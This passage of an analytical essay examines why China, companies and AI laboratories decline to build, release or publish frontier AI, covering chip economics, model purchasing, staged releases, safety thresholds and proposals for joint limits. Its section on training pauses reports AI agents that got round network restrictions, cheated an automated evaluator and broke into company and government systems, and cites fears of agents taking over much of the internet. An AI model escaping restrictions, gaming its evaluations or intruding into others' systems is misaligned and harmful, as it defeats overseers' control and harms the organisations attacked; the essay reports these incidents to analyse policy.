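Sheehan mentions a suggestion by the analyst Julian Gewirtz that the emphasis on applications could be a smoke screen for a hidden AGI programme. He can't rule it out, but he thinks a campaign this large shows real priorities, because it directs scarce chips, money and officials' attention towards applications. A frontier project would also be harder to hide than centrifuges. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, a tenth of China's computing would draw about 0.24 gigawatts, as much as 190,000 American homes, and Chinese chips would probably need more. Satellite images could reveal a site of that size, but not whether it was training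 a secret model or running a shopping app, so a programme could still be hidden inside an ordinary commercial data centre.

### Four explanations that fit the same documents

The plans are consistent with at least four reasons for putting adoption first. The government may doubt that AGI is near. It may have more pressing uses for AI, since China's population has shrunk for four years and youth unemployment is 19%. It may fear losing political control. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned publicly in September 2026 that AI could threaten "political security". American controls have also made the best chips scarce, which gives the government good reason to argue that adoption matters more.

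| Main reason | What to expect if it is right | Record up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about AGI | A central project soon after convincing progress | AGI added to the plan, no central project announced |
| Industrial priorities | New chips go mostly to running models in industry and services | Targets for use, none for model ability |
| Political control | Regulators delay strong models, including Chinese ones | Long delays in 2023, easier registration from 2024 |
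| Scarce chips | Larger training runs as soon as chips become available | Beijing limited imports when Washington allowed more |

Political control explains delays in releasing models better than it explains a lack of interest in building them. Regulators blocked the wide release of chatbots for the first eight months of 2023, according to Sheehan, but a company can train a model while it waits for a licence. A government that fears losing control might also want the strongest models in its own hands. In October China proposed restricting exports of some AI technology, which shows that officials think it valuable enough to keep at home. This somewhat weakens the explanation that they doubt AI's value.

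The most informative event so far is Beijing's decision to restrict imports of Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than the H100. Beijing did this to protect its own chipmakers after the United States relaxed its controls on sales to China, Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have bought every chip it could, so the decision is good evidence against a sprint, and against the idea that scarcity alone explains Chinese policy. It is weak evidence about a longer race, because a government that expected AGI in the 2030s might well accept slower progress now to develop chips that other countries could not withhold. Arcesati describes a compromise in which China allows some foreign chips for advanced work while Huawei and others catch up.

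Who receives the next large supply of chips would be better evidence. If ministries gather the chips for one laboratory, doubt or scarcity is the more likely explanation for the earlier policy. If officials leave them with cloud companies that mostly serve businesses, industrial priorities explain more. Internal papers could show whether officials seriously discussed AGI before deciding against a central project, but they may stay closed for decades. A change in the advisers' views would also help test the role of doubt, but only if it came before a change in policy.

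### Whether adoption first is restraint

Chinese companies are trying to build frontier AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai train models as close to the frontier as their money and chips allow, and the government encourages them. No public evidence shows that Beijing has given up a valuable system because of the harm it might do, so China does not meet AI Impacts' stricter standard for resisting a temptation.

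The government has declined a narrower step, concentrating the country's computing in a single crash programme. Judging by the figures above, it probably could have started one, though this would have left everyone else badly short of chips. No outside power could have stopped it from assembling the chips already in China. The choice is about pace and resembles hedging, though private companies are meanwhile building near-frontier models. The state supports its chip industry, studies very large clusters and "explores" AGI, all of which would help it set up a central project faster if it later wanted one.

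The four explanations would last for different lengths of time. China's population will keep ageing for decades, and its chipmakers need years to catch up, but one convincing demonstration could end doubt about AGI within months. In 2025 ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors to centralise resources sharply while changing their public tone. Nobody has yet reported such centralisation, but the tone has shifted a little. *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the science minister included "AI scientist" platforms, which automate research, among his national priorities.

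## Companies that stopped building frontier models or never began

A government may want a frontier model for security or prestige, but a company has to earn back what it spends on one. In his essay *The Moonshot* (June 2026), Leicht observed that even firms close to the frontier "don't see a business case in being second-best". In the earlier rule, O for a company is the profit it can keep from owning a model, and A is the profit it can make with someone else's.

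### Making a model or buying one

A company that needs AI for its own products can buy it at a price f per unit of use. Or it can build a model, which costs F a year to create and keep up to date and c per unit to run. Building is cheaper only if the company's yearly use, q, is large enough:

q > F / (f − c).

As an invented example, suppose building a model has a fixed cost F of $600 million a year, and a million tokens cost $5 to buy or $2 to run in-house. Building would save money only if the company processed more than 200 trillion tokens a year. Open-weight models raise that threshold steeply because anyone with suitable chips can host one, and competition pushes the price f down towards the running cost c. At a price of $2.10 per million tokens, the company would need to process 6,000 trillion tokens a year, thirty times as many.

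A company that builds a model to sell has to recover the cost before a better model appears. A model that costs $600 million to build and stays attractive for six months must bring in $100 million a month after running costs, or $200 million a month if a rival overtakes it after three months.

Free models can also overtake closed ones. Amazon (2026) tested several models on software tasks from its own businesses, whose data it had kept out of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 58.6% of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved 55.3% and 40.8%. Amazon chose the tasks and had its own model to promote, but it had no obvious reason to favor Kimi.

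Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a follower loses more money every year if following costs a steady percentage of what leading costs and most of the revenue goes to the leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed too little to show whether that percentage is steady. Leicht also doubts that the best researchers will join a developer they think has already failed, and without them it is hard to catch up.

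### A search engine that changed supplier twice

A second-rank developer can lose a customer quickly. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that presents itself as green and European, left OpenAI for Mistral in May 2026 and left Mistral by October. It now uses several open-weight models, including the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi, through the German platform Melious. TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, said the change had roughly halved costs and improved quality. He also complained of overloaded servers at Mistral.

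Ecosia had other motives besides cost. Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, lists quality, sovereignty and France's nuclear power among its grievances. Leaving a French company for Chinese models is consistent with the concern about sovereignty because the models run on European servers, according to Huxiu, and Melious can replace one with another, so Ecosia depends less on any single developer than it did before.

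Amazon's comparison helps explain why Ecosia could move so easily. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Mistral Large 4 scored 86.7, GLM 5.3 scored 87.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0, while Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models in the world, scored 84.4. When scores are this close, a buyer can choose by price and reliability. But on Amazon's own test of very long software tasks, Fable 5.2 solved 72.6% and no open-weight model solved more than 20.5%, so the leading developers can still charge a high price for difficult work.

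How much a failure costs decides which model is the better buy. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, costs $1.41 for each software task and solves 65.4% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 85.3%. Assume, for illustration, that Opus costs ten times as much, or $14.10 a task. Let h be the cost of having a person repair a failed task. Opus is the cheaper choice if

14.10 + 0.147h < 1.41 + 0.346h,

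which happens when h is more than about $64. That is less than forty minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so a software company may well pay for the better model. A search engine, whose users can simply rephrase a question, probably won't.

Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers, runs entirely on models it buys. Huxiu reports that it was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion, about a third of Mistral's, so investors will value a company highly even if it owns no frontier model. When asked, its founder said that getting the newest models later than American competitors was of course a disadvantage.

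### Four start-ups that gave up

Within about six months in 2024, four well-known start-ups stopped trying to build leading general models. The reasons in the table come from the companies or their chief executives. Some of the sums, including both payments, come from press reports.

| Company | Money raised | Date | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, US | About $1.5 billion | March 2024 | Its founders and most staff joined Microsoft, which paid about $650 million. The rest adapt AI for businesses | No wish to compete with companies building ever larger computing clusters |
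| Adept, US | About $415 million | June 2024 | Its chief executive and part of the team joined Amazon, which licensed its technology | Building general models as well as a product would have taken too much fundraising |
| Character.AI, US | More than $150 million | August 2024 | Its founders joined Google, which paid about $2.7 billion, mostly for a licence | Other developers' models had become widely available |
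| Aleph Alpha, Germany | More than $500 million announced, much of it grants and orders | September 2024 | It turned to software that lets customers run various models | A European language model was not enough of a business |

Each company had enough money to train a respectable model, and Inflection's last one came close to GPT-4 by Inflection's own tests. But none could have kept up for long. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. At that rate, all the money Inflection had ever raised would have lasted less than four months, Adept's a month and Character.AI's about eleven days. These companies do not meet the test for a real refusal because they lacked the means to lead.

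They could choose whether to follow, and most of them took a better offer. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and Google then paid more than twice that without buying the company. Character.AI said it had needed to train its own models when it started but no longer did. It did not say it was short of money. The following year its new chief executive said it had given up its founders' ambition of building AGI. Aleph Alpha had no such offer in 2024, and its founder has since left. By June 2026 Leicht was treating it and Canada's Cohere as one organisation.

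Most of the people who left these companies went on building AI for richer employers. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and Adept's David Luan ran a research laboratory at Amazon. Several companies stopped trying to reach the frontier, but the total effort to reach it probably did not fall.

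### Apple pays Google

Apple is the best example of a company that could have paid for a frontier model and did not. It made a net profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, more than five times what Anthropic appears to spend annually on making models. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini for several years. Apple had decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation, according to the companies' joint statement (Google, 2026).

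Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites its earlier report that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. That is a low price for Apple, less than 1% of its annual profit, or roughly $4 for every iPhone it sells in a year. Google also pays Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in the iPhone's browser. With that much at stake, Google is unlikely to cut Apple off, so Apple's access to the technology is more secure than an ordinary customer's.

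Apple gave a second reason in June, when it presented the new version of its voice assistant, Siri. Craig Federighi, its software chief, said that some companies appeared to be pursuing "AI for the sake of AI" without clear regard for the people it should serve. But Apple had promised a much better Siri in 2024 and never delivered it, and it later settled a lawsuit from customers, according to Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* (2026). If Apple had held back out of caution, it would hardly have promised that upgrade first or bought the same kind of AI from a competitor.

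The failure makes Apple harder to classify. It had the money but could not turn it into a leading model in two years, much as the European Union has struggled to put its wealth behind one project. It could have tried again with a much larger budget, as Meta did. Apple also had little commercial reason to hurry, because iPhone sales were growing by double digits in nearly every country in early 2026 even though it had no competitive AI product.

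Apple also has not stopped making models altogether. According to the Gulf News article, Apple used a version of Gemini instead of technology developed internally. But Charlton (2026), in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, reports that Apple describes the new models as developed jointly with Google and adapted to run on Apple's own devices and servers. In both accounts, Apple did not build the foundation by itself.

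Apple's approach may change. According to *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026), John Ternus, who took over as chief executive in September, pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI plan. The report is second-hand, and a more ambitious plan could still rely on Google's models.

### Amazon and SpaceXAI use their chips differently

Amazon is one of the few companies that could fund a frontier model from its own revenue. It planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres. Yet it designed its Ergo model to be "one of the fastest and lowest-cost models available today". On Amazon's own software tasks, Ergo averages 14.3 minutes, compared with 21.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and costs about 10% less.

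Amazon has good commercial reasons to choose a cheap model. It rents out computers, and Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that the fastest version of Ergo runs on chips that Amazon designed. The company intends to tune other developers' models for the same chips. A free model can therefore be profitable if it makes customers want more computing. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it already earns something from frontier models without having to build one alone.

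Amazon describes Ergo as a "frontier open-weights" model that is "in the mix with the frontier", not as a decision to stay behind. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored 74.2, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 71.3. It was far behind on harder tests, scoring 21.3 on one set of scientific tasks against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon deliberately emphasized price, but it may have built the best model it could and then advertised its strengths. Its hiring from Adept suggests that it wanted to get closer to the frontier.

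SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns more chips than most developers and rents some of them to a competitor. Leicht cites its deal with Anthropic as a sign that close followers see little profit in carrying on. The rent is a real cost of building. At an assumed $2 an hour, 100,000 H100 chips would bring in

100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.75 billion a year,

and a developer that trains with them gives up that money even though it already owns the chips. When a competitor can earn more from a chip than its owner can, the owner has good reason to rent it out.

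The deal probably means that SpaceXAI has reduced its commitment to its own models, though outsiders can't measure by how much. It does not show that the company has given up on them. Its Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026, and a company can rent out older chips while it trains on newer ones.

### Microsoft and Meta change course

In April 2025 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, told CNBC that the company's strategy was to play "a very tight second". He said Microsoft could do the same work more cheaply by letting others build the most advanced models and following three to six months later.

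Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. When the two companies renegotiated in October 2025, they removed that ban, and Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Within days, Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence. The strategy he had described was therefore partly a contractual obligation, and the economic reasons he gave may have mattered less than the contract. The quick change suggests that Microsoft wanted to build its own frontier model once it was allowed to, even though it could still use OpenAI's.

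Meta kept building models but fell behind, then spent heavily to catch up. Developers received its Llama 4 models poorly in April 2025. In June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. It offered some researchers pay packages reported at more than $100 million. Mark Zuckerberg said that autumn that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that he thought being too slow was the greater risk.

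One reason Zuckerberg had given in 2024 was that he didn't want to depend on a competitor again, after Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could offer there. Mistral uses a similar argument to persuade European governments, but Meta can fund its independence with advertising revenue. Despite that money, its laboratory is not yet a clear success. Leicht described it in June 2026 as troubled by internal quarrels, and Meta's open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, solved 28.1% of Amazon's software tasks, less than half of Ergo's score.

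### Whether higher returns would bring the others back

The main reason on record in every case above was commercial or contractual, except that Ecosia gave a wider list of complaints. None of these companies said that it had stopped because a more capable model would be dangerous. Federighi came closest to saying so, but Apple was buying a more capable model at the time. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about conscience, the motive that AI Impacts looks for. They are much better evidence that buying a model can be attractive enough to keep even a very rich company from building one.

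If companies decline to build frontier models for commercial reasons, they should start building them when the expected returns rise. Microsoft only partly supports this, because its contract changed at the same time. Meta increased its spending because Zuckerberg came to expect far more from the technology, even though Meta's existing models were doing badly. Apple has the money to do the same if Ternus decides that people will choose phones for the quality of their AI. These companies can change their minds because their other businesses make large profits.

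Most of the start-ups cannot return to building frontier models. Inflection and Adept lost the people who would have trained the next model, and the cost of starting again has risen several times over since 2024. Higher returns would attract new companies or make investors more generous to Mistral, but they would not reunite Adept's old team. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round led by the South Korean chipmaker Samsung, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet* (2026).

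Lack of money is also only part of the reason the start-ups stopped. Adept came closest to giving it as the reason. Inflection and Character.AI still had investors, but their funds were small compared with the cost of the next stage, and a richer company offered each of them a way out before they had to raise more. Aleph Alpha's founder thought the likely revenue could not justify the investment, which is a judgement about O as much as about C.

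Any company that buys its models assumes that the leading developers will keep selling them. The US order in June kept Anthropic's two strongest models offline for 18 days, by Huxiu's count. If developers began keeping their best models for themselves, Apple and Legora would have to weigh the cost of building their own against the value of the models still for sale.

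## AI laboratories that hold back what they have built

Developers already keep some of their best work to themselves. A laboratory can decline to train a model, to release one it has trained, or to publish how it got a result. A company that doesn't release a model has still built it and can use it in-house, though people often describe the model as one the company chose not to build.

| Case | Training | Release | Methods |
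|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Went ahead | Four stages over nine months | Paper published, data and training code withheld |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Went ahead | Waited about a year | Safety work published, capabilities work generally not |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Went ahead | Selected organisations only | Some results published |
| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | Slowed and paused | Strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers only | Account of safety tests published |
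| Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026 | Went ahead | Models still unreleased | Withheld |

### Release in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a sentence into a plausible page of prose. The laboratory published a paper and a version with 124 million parameters but held back the full model, saying that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. By then several universities had studied the risks at its request, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

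OpenAI had no product to sell, so it lost almost nothing by waiting, and headlines about an AI too dangerous to release made it famous. Publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the next nine months, when OpenAI did unglamorous work on detecting machine-written text. In August, two young researchers from Brown University reproduced the full model using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had predicted in February that others could do this. A staged release delays access only until another competent team catches up, which took six months for GPT-2.

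OpenAI never published the parameters of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and sold access to it from 2020. The company said that selling access made misuse easier to stop and helped to pay for research. Caution and revenue were then both reasons to keep the model closed, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

According to Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT came out before then, in November 2022, and reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, so Anthropic may have given up a great deal by waiting.

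Nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would be. Anthropic was a small company without a consumer product, and serving millions of people would have been expensive. It published its explanation for holding Claude back days before Claude's public launch, when a reputation for caution could attract customers. If the explanation is accurate, this is the closest any laboratory has come to AI Impacts' stricter standard, under which an actor gives up expected value because of harm to others. Documents from 2022 showing what Anthropic's leaders expected to earn would help settle whether the company gave up expected value.

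Google also held back chatbots, though it had plenty of money to run them. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020 but decided against a public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. Google announced a stronger one, LaMDA, in 2021 but didn't offer the public a general chatbot until 2023, after ChatGPT came out. A rude or inaccurate chatbot could have damaged Google's profitable search business, and the company became less cautious within months of a competitor threatening that business.

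In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's review in June found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore real, though warnings about it also promoted the model.

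Anthropic may also have been short of chips, since a large model is expensive to serve. But on 9 June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A company that only lacked chips would have rationed every kind of request. Filtering the risky ones fits a concern about misuse, or about liability for it, which leads to the same precautions. The government order that briefly took Fable 5 offline later that month doesn't count as restraint, because Anthropic didn't choose it.

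Officials had also begun to ask for a role before release. A voluntary federal scheme, which the Internet Governance Project (2026) discussed in June, lets developers give the government confidential access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier proposal was for 90 days. A laboratory that delays a release under such a scheme may be acting out of caution or to protect its relations with Washington.

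### Keeping methods secret

Laboratories used to publish how they trained their models. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Publishing a method that helps a competitor also speeds up AI development across the field, so a company can honestly give both reasons for withholding it.

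The same problem arose when Anthropic let METR, which evaluates AI systems, examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

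Anthropic's handling of its cryptography findings is a better test of motive, because it published some and withheld others in the same year. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, according to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026).

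Competitive secrecy would have been as good a reason to hide the July methods as the December ones. But the potential harm had changed, which supports the companies' explanation. They also brought forward their own switch to quantum-resistant standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. A company interested only in attention could have skipped that effort and expense.

Government pressure is harder to rule out. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, so the decision to stay silent may have been partly the government's. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that a notice signed by the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". A joint notice from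 three federal agencies the same day was closer to the companies' view.

Secrecy may not last because, as with GPT-2, others may do the same work. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. Withholding the methods gives banks, browser makers and governments time in which they could replace the weak algorithms.

### Declining to train

No laboratory is publicly known to have planned a frontier model, had the means to train it and then permanently abandoned it because it was dangerous. In April 2023, weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI was short of chips and busy serving ChatGPT at the time, and it later trained GPT-5, so the delay looks like ordinary scheduling.

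The clearest temporary halts came in 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN-mandated panel's account. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation runs got round network restrictions and cheated an automated evaluator. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

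OpenAI then halted training. On 7 August it also slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on 25 September the company disclosed that agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and paused training again within hours. It promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again.

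Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It resumed most of the work under new safeguards.

These pauses count as real refusals under the wider test, though they lasted only weeks. Both companies had the means to carry on, no outside power is known to have stopped them, and they held back because of what their models had done. They may have acted out of conscience, but they may also have feared lawsuits and embarrassment before a planned share sale. OpenAI also had to repair its test environment in any case, so its pause was partly for repairs.

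Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The direct cost has an upper limit that anyone can estimate. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is about $50 billion. If half of it goes on research, as in 2025, then leaving every research chip idle would waste

25 / 52 ≈ $0.5 billion a week.

The true figure was probably much lower, because the company could use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during the August slowdown. Lost time against competitors may have cost more, but the delay was short. Epoch AI was already testing a newer version of Astra in mid-November.

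### What a safety threshold requires

OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of a rule it had already written. Most leading developers publish a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. Staff test new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, or the tests can't rule out that it has, the company must have specified safeguards in place before going further.

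OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, so the rating can slow training. Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines that level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

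OpenAI announced on 1 September, 25 days after the slowdown, that it would soon release Astra broadly. It limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The threshold delayed the model and narrowed its release but did not stop OpenAI from finishing or selling it. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

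Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor reports that the company replaced this commitment with more flexible responses, and that an executive told TIME it made little sense to commit alone while competitors raced ahead. TIME reported in February 2026 that the new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

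On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies when AI speeds up AI research enough. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

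Reaching this threshold did not stop anything. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the day before the filing, and the newer policy involves assessing the risk and strengthening safeguards, with no automatic halt. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so the statement is more reliable than a blog post. But news that AI is speeding up a company's research also appeals to potential investors. Each company also writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did.

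### Why pausing alone can cost much and change little

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) draws on game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. In an invented example, two equally strong laboratories, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to race or slow down for a year. All figures are in billions of dollars.

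If they make the same choice, they share the market. Each earns 10 if both race and 9 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns 2 and the other earns 17. Each also bears part of the expected damage from an accident, which is 6 if both race, 5 if one does and 1 if neither does. The table gives profit minus damage, with Alder's result first.

| | Birch races | Birch slows down |
|---|---|---|
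| Alder races | 4, 4 | 12, −3 |
| Alder slows down | −3, 12 | 8, 8 |

If Birch races, slowing down would cost Alder 8 in profit and reduce its expected damage by only 1. If Birch slows down, Alder still does better by racing, getting 12 instead of 8. Both therefore race and get 4 each, half of what they would get by slowing down together.

A law that fined any laboratory for racing would change the result if the fine were large enough. With a fine above 7, each laboratory does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. A fine between 4 and 7 is enough only if each laboratory expects the other to slow down too. With a fine below 4, both still race.

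Repeated decisions can also help, because a laboratory that breaks an agreement this year can expect its competitor to race in every later year. Let δ be the weight that a laboratory gives next year's result relative to this year's, so that 1 means they matter equally. If each can see at once what the other is doing, keeping the agreement pays when

8 / (1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 4δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5.

If cheating stays hidden for two years, the requirement rises to δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. Outside inspectors make an agreement easier to keep because they can expose cheating sooner. A laboratory that expects the winner to be decided soon gives later years little weight (a low δ), so it will be hard to hold to any promise.

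The real pauses of 2026 are consistent with this, because they were short and concerned the companies' own faults. A laboratory whose agents are breaking into other people's systems may face large losses itself, and a few weeks of repairs remove much of that risk whatever its competitors do. But most of the benefit of slowing down for a year to make the world safer would go to others.

The example may overstate how much a company loses by acting alone. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which recruits and customers reward the more careful company and others copy it. He writes that when new employees have turned down other companies, Anthropic asks them to tell those companies which safety practice attracted them, and that the companies then take more interest in it. Mark Zuckerberg argues that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. In the table, such rewards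 would have to be worth more than 7 to make slowing down alone worthwhile. Such rewards could more easily persuade a company to adopt a small precaution than to accept a year's delay.

### Proposals for joint limits

In his September plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a devoted group. He feared that a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers study current models, which are now advanced enough to show what can go wrong.

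His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is the least demanding and makes the others easier to check. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

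Amodei wrote that his plan to pace AI development does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His outline for legislation includes testing, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

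The motive is again open to doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that a limit on everyone's speed would help to preserve its lead. This would explain why Zuckerberg, whose company was trying to catch up, opposed the idea, but it explains less well why Altman and Elon Musk, who were also behind Anthropic, supported it. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, accepts that this is sometimes true, but says that at other times the company has not done so or has had its hand forced.

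OpenAI changed its position during the year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, a day before Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, though they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

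Such limits need a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed one on 22 November. Before a model learns to answer questions, it learns to predict the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining. Testers give it text it hasn't seen and record how much probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the loss, and

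perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, which is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, no laboratory would go below an agreed level until its ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

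Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good answers.

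A limit on loss would not distinguish between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904. Yet GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that shifting effort to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, may also be more dangerous than letting pretraining improve. A laboratory could evade the limit in other ways too, for example by leaving computer code out of pretraining, so that the model does badly on a test made of code, and teaching it to program afterwards.

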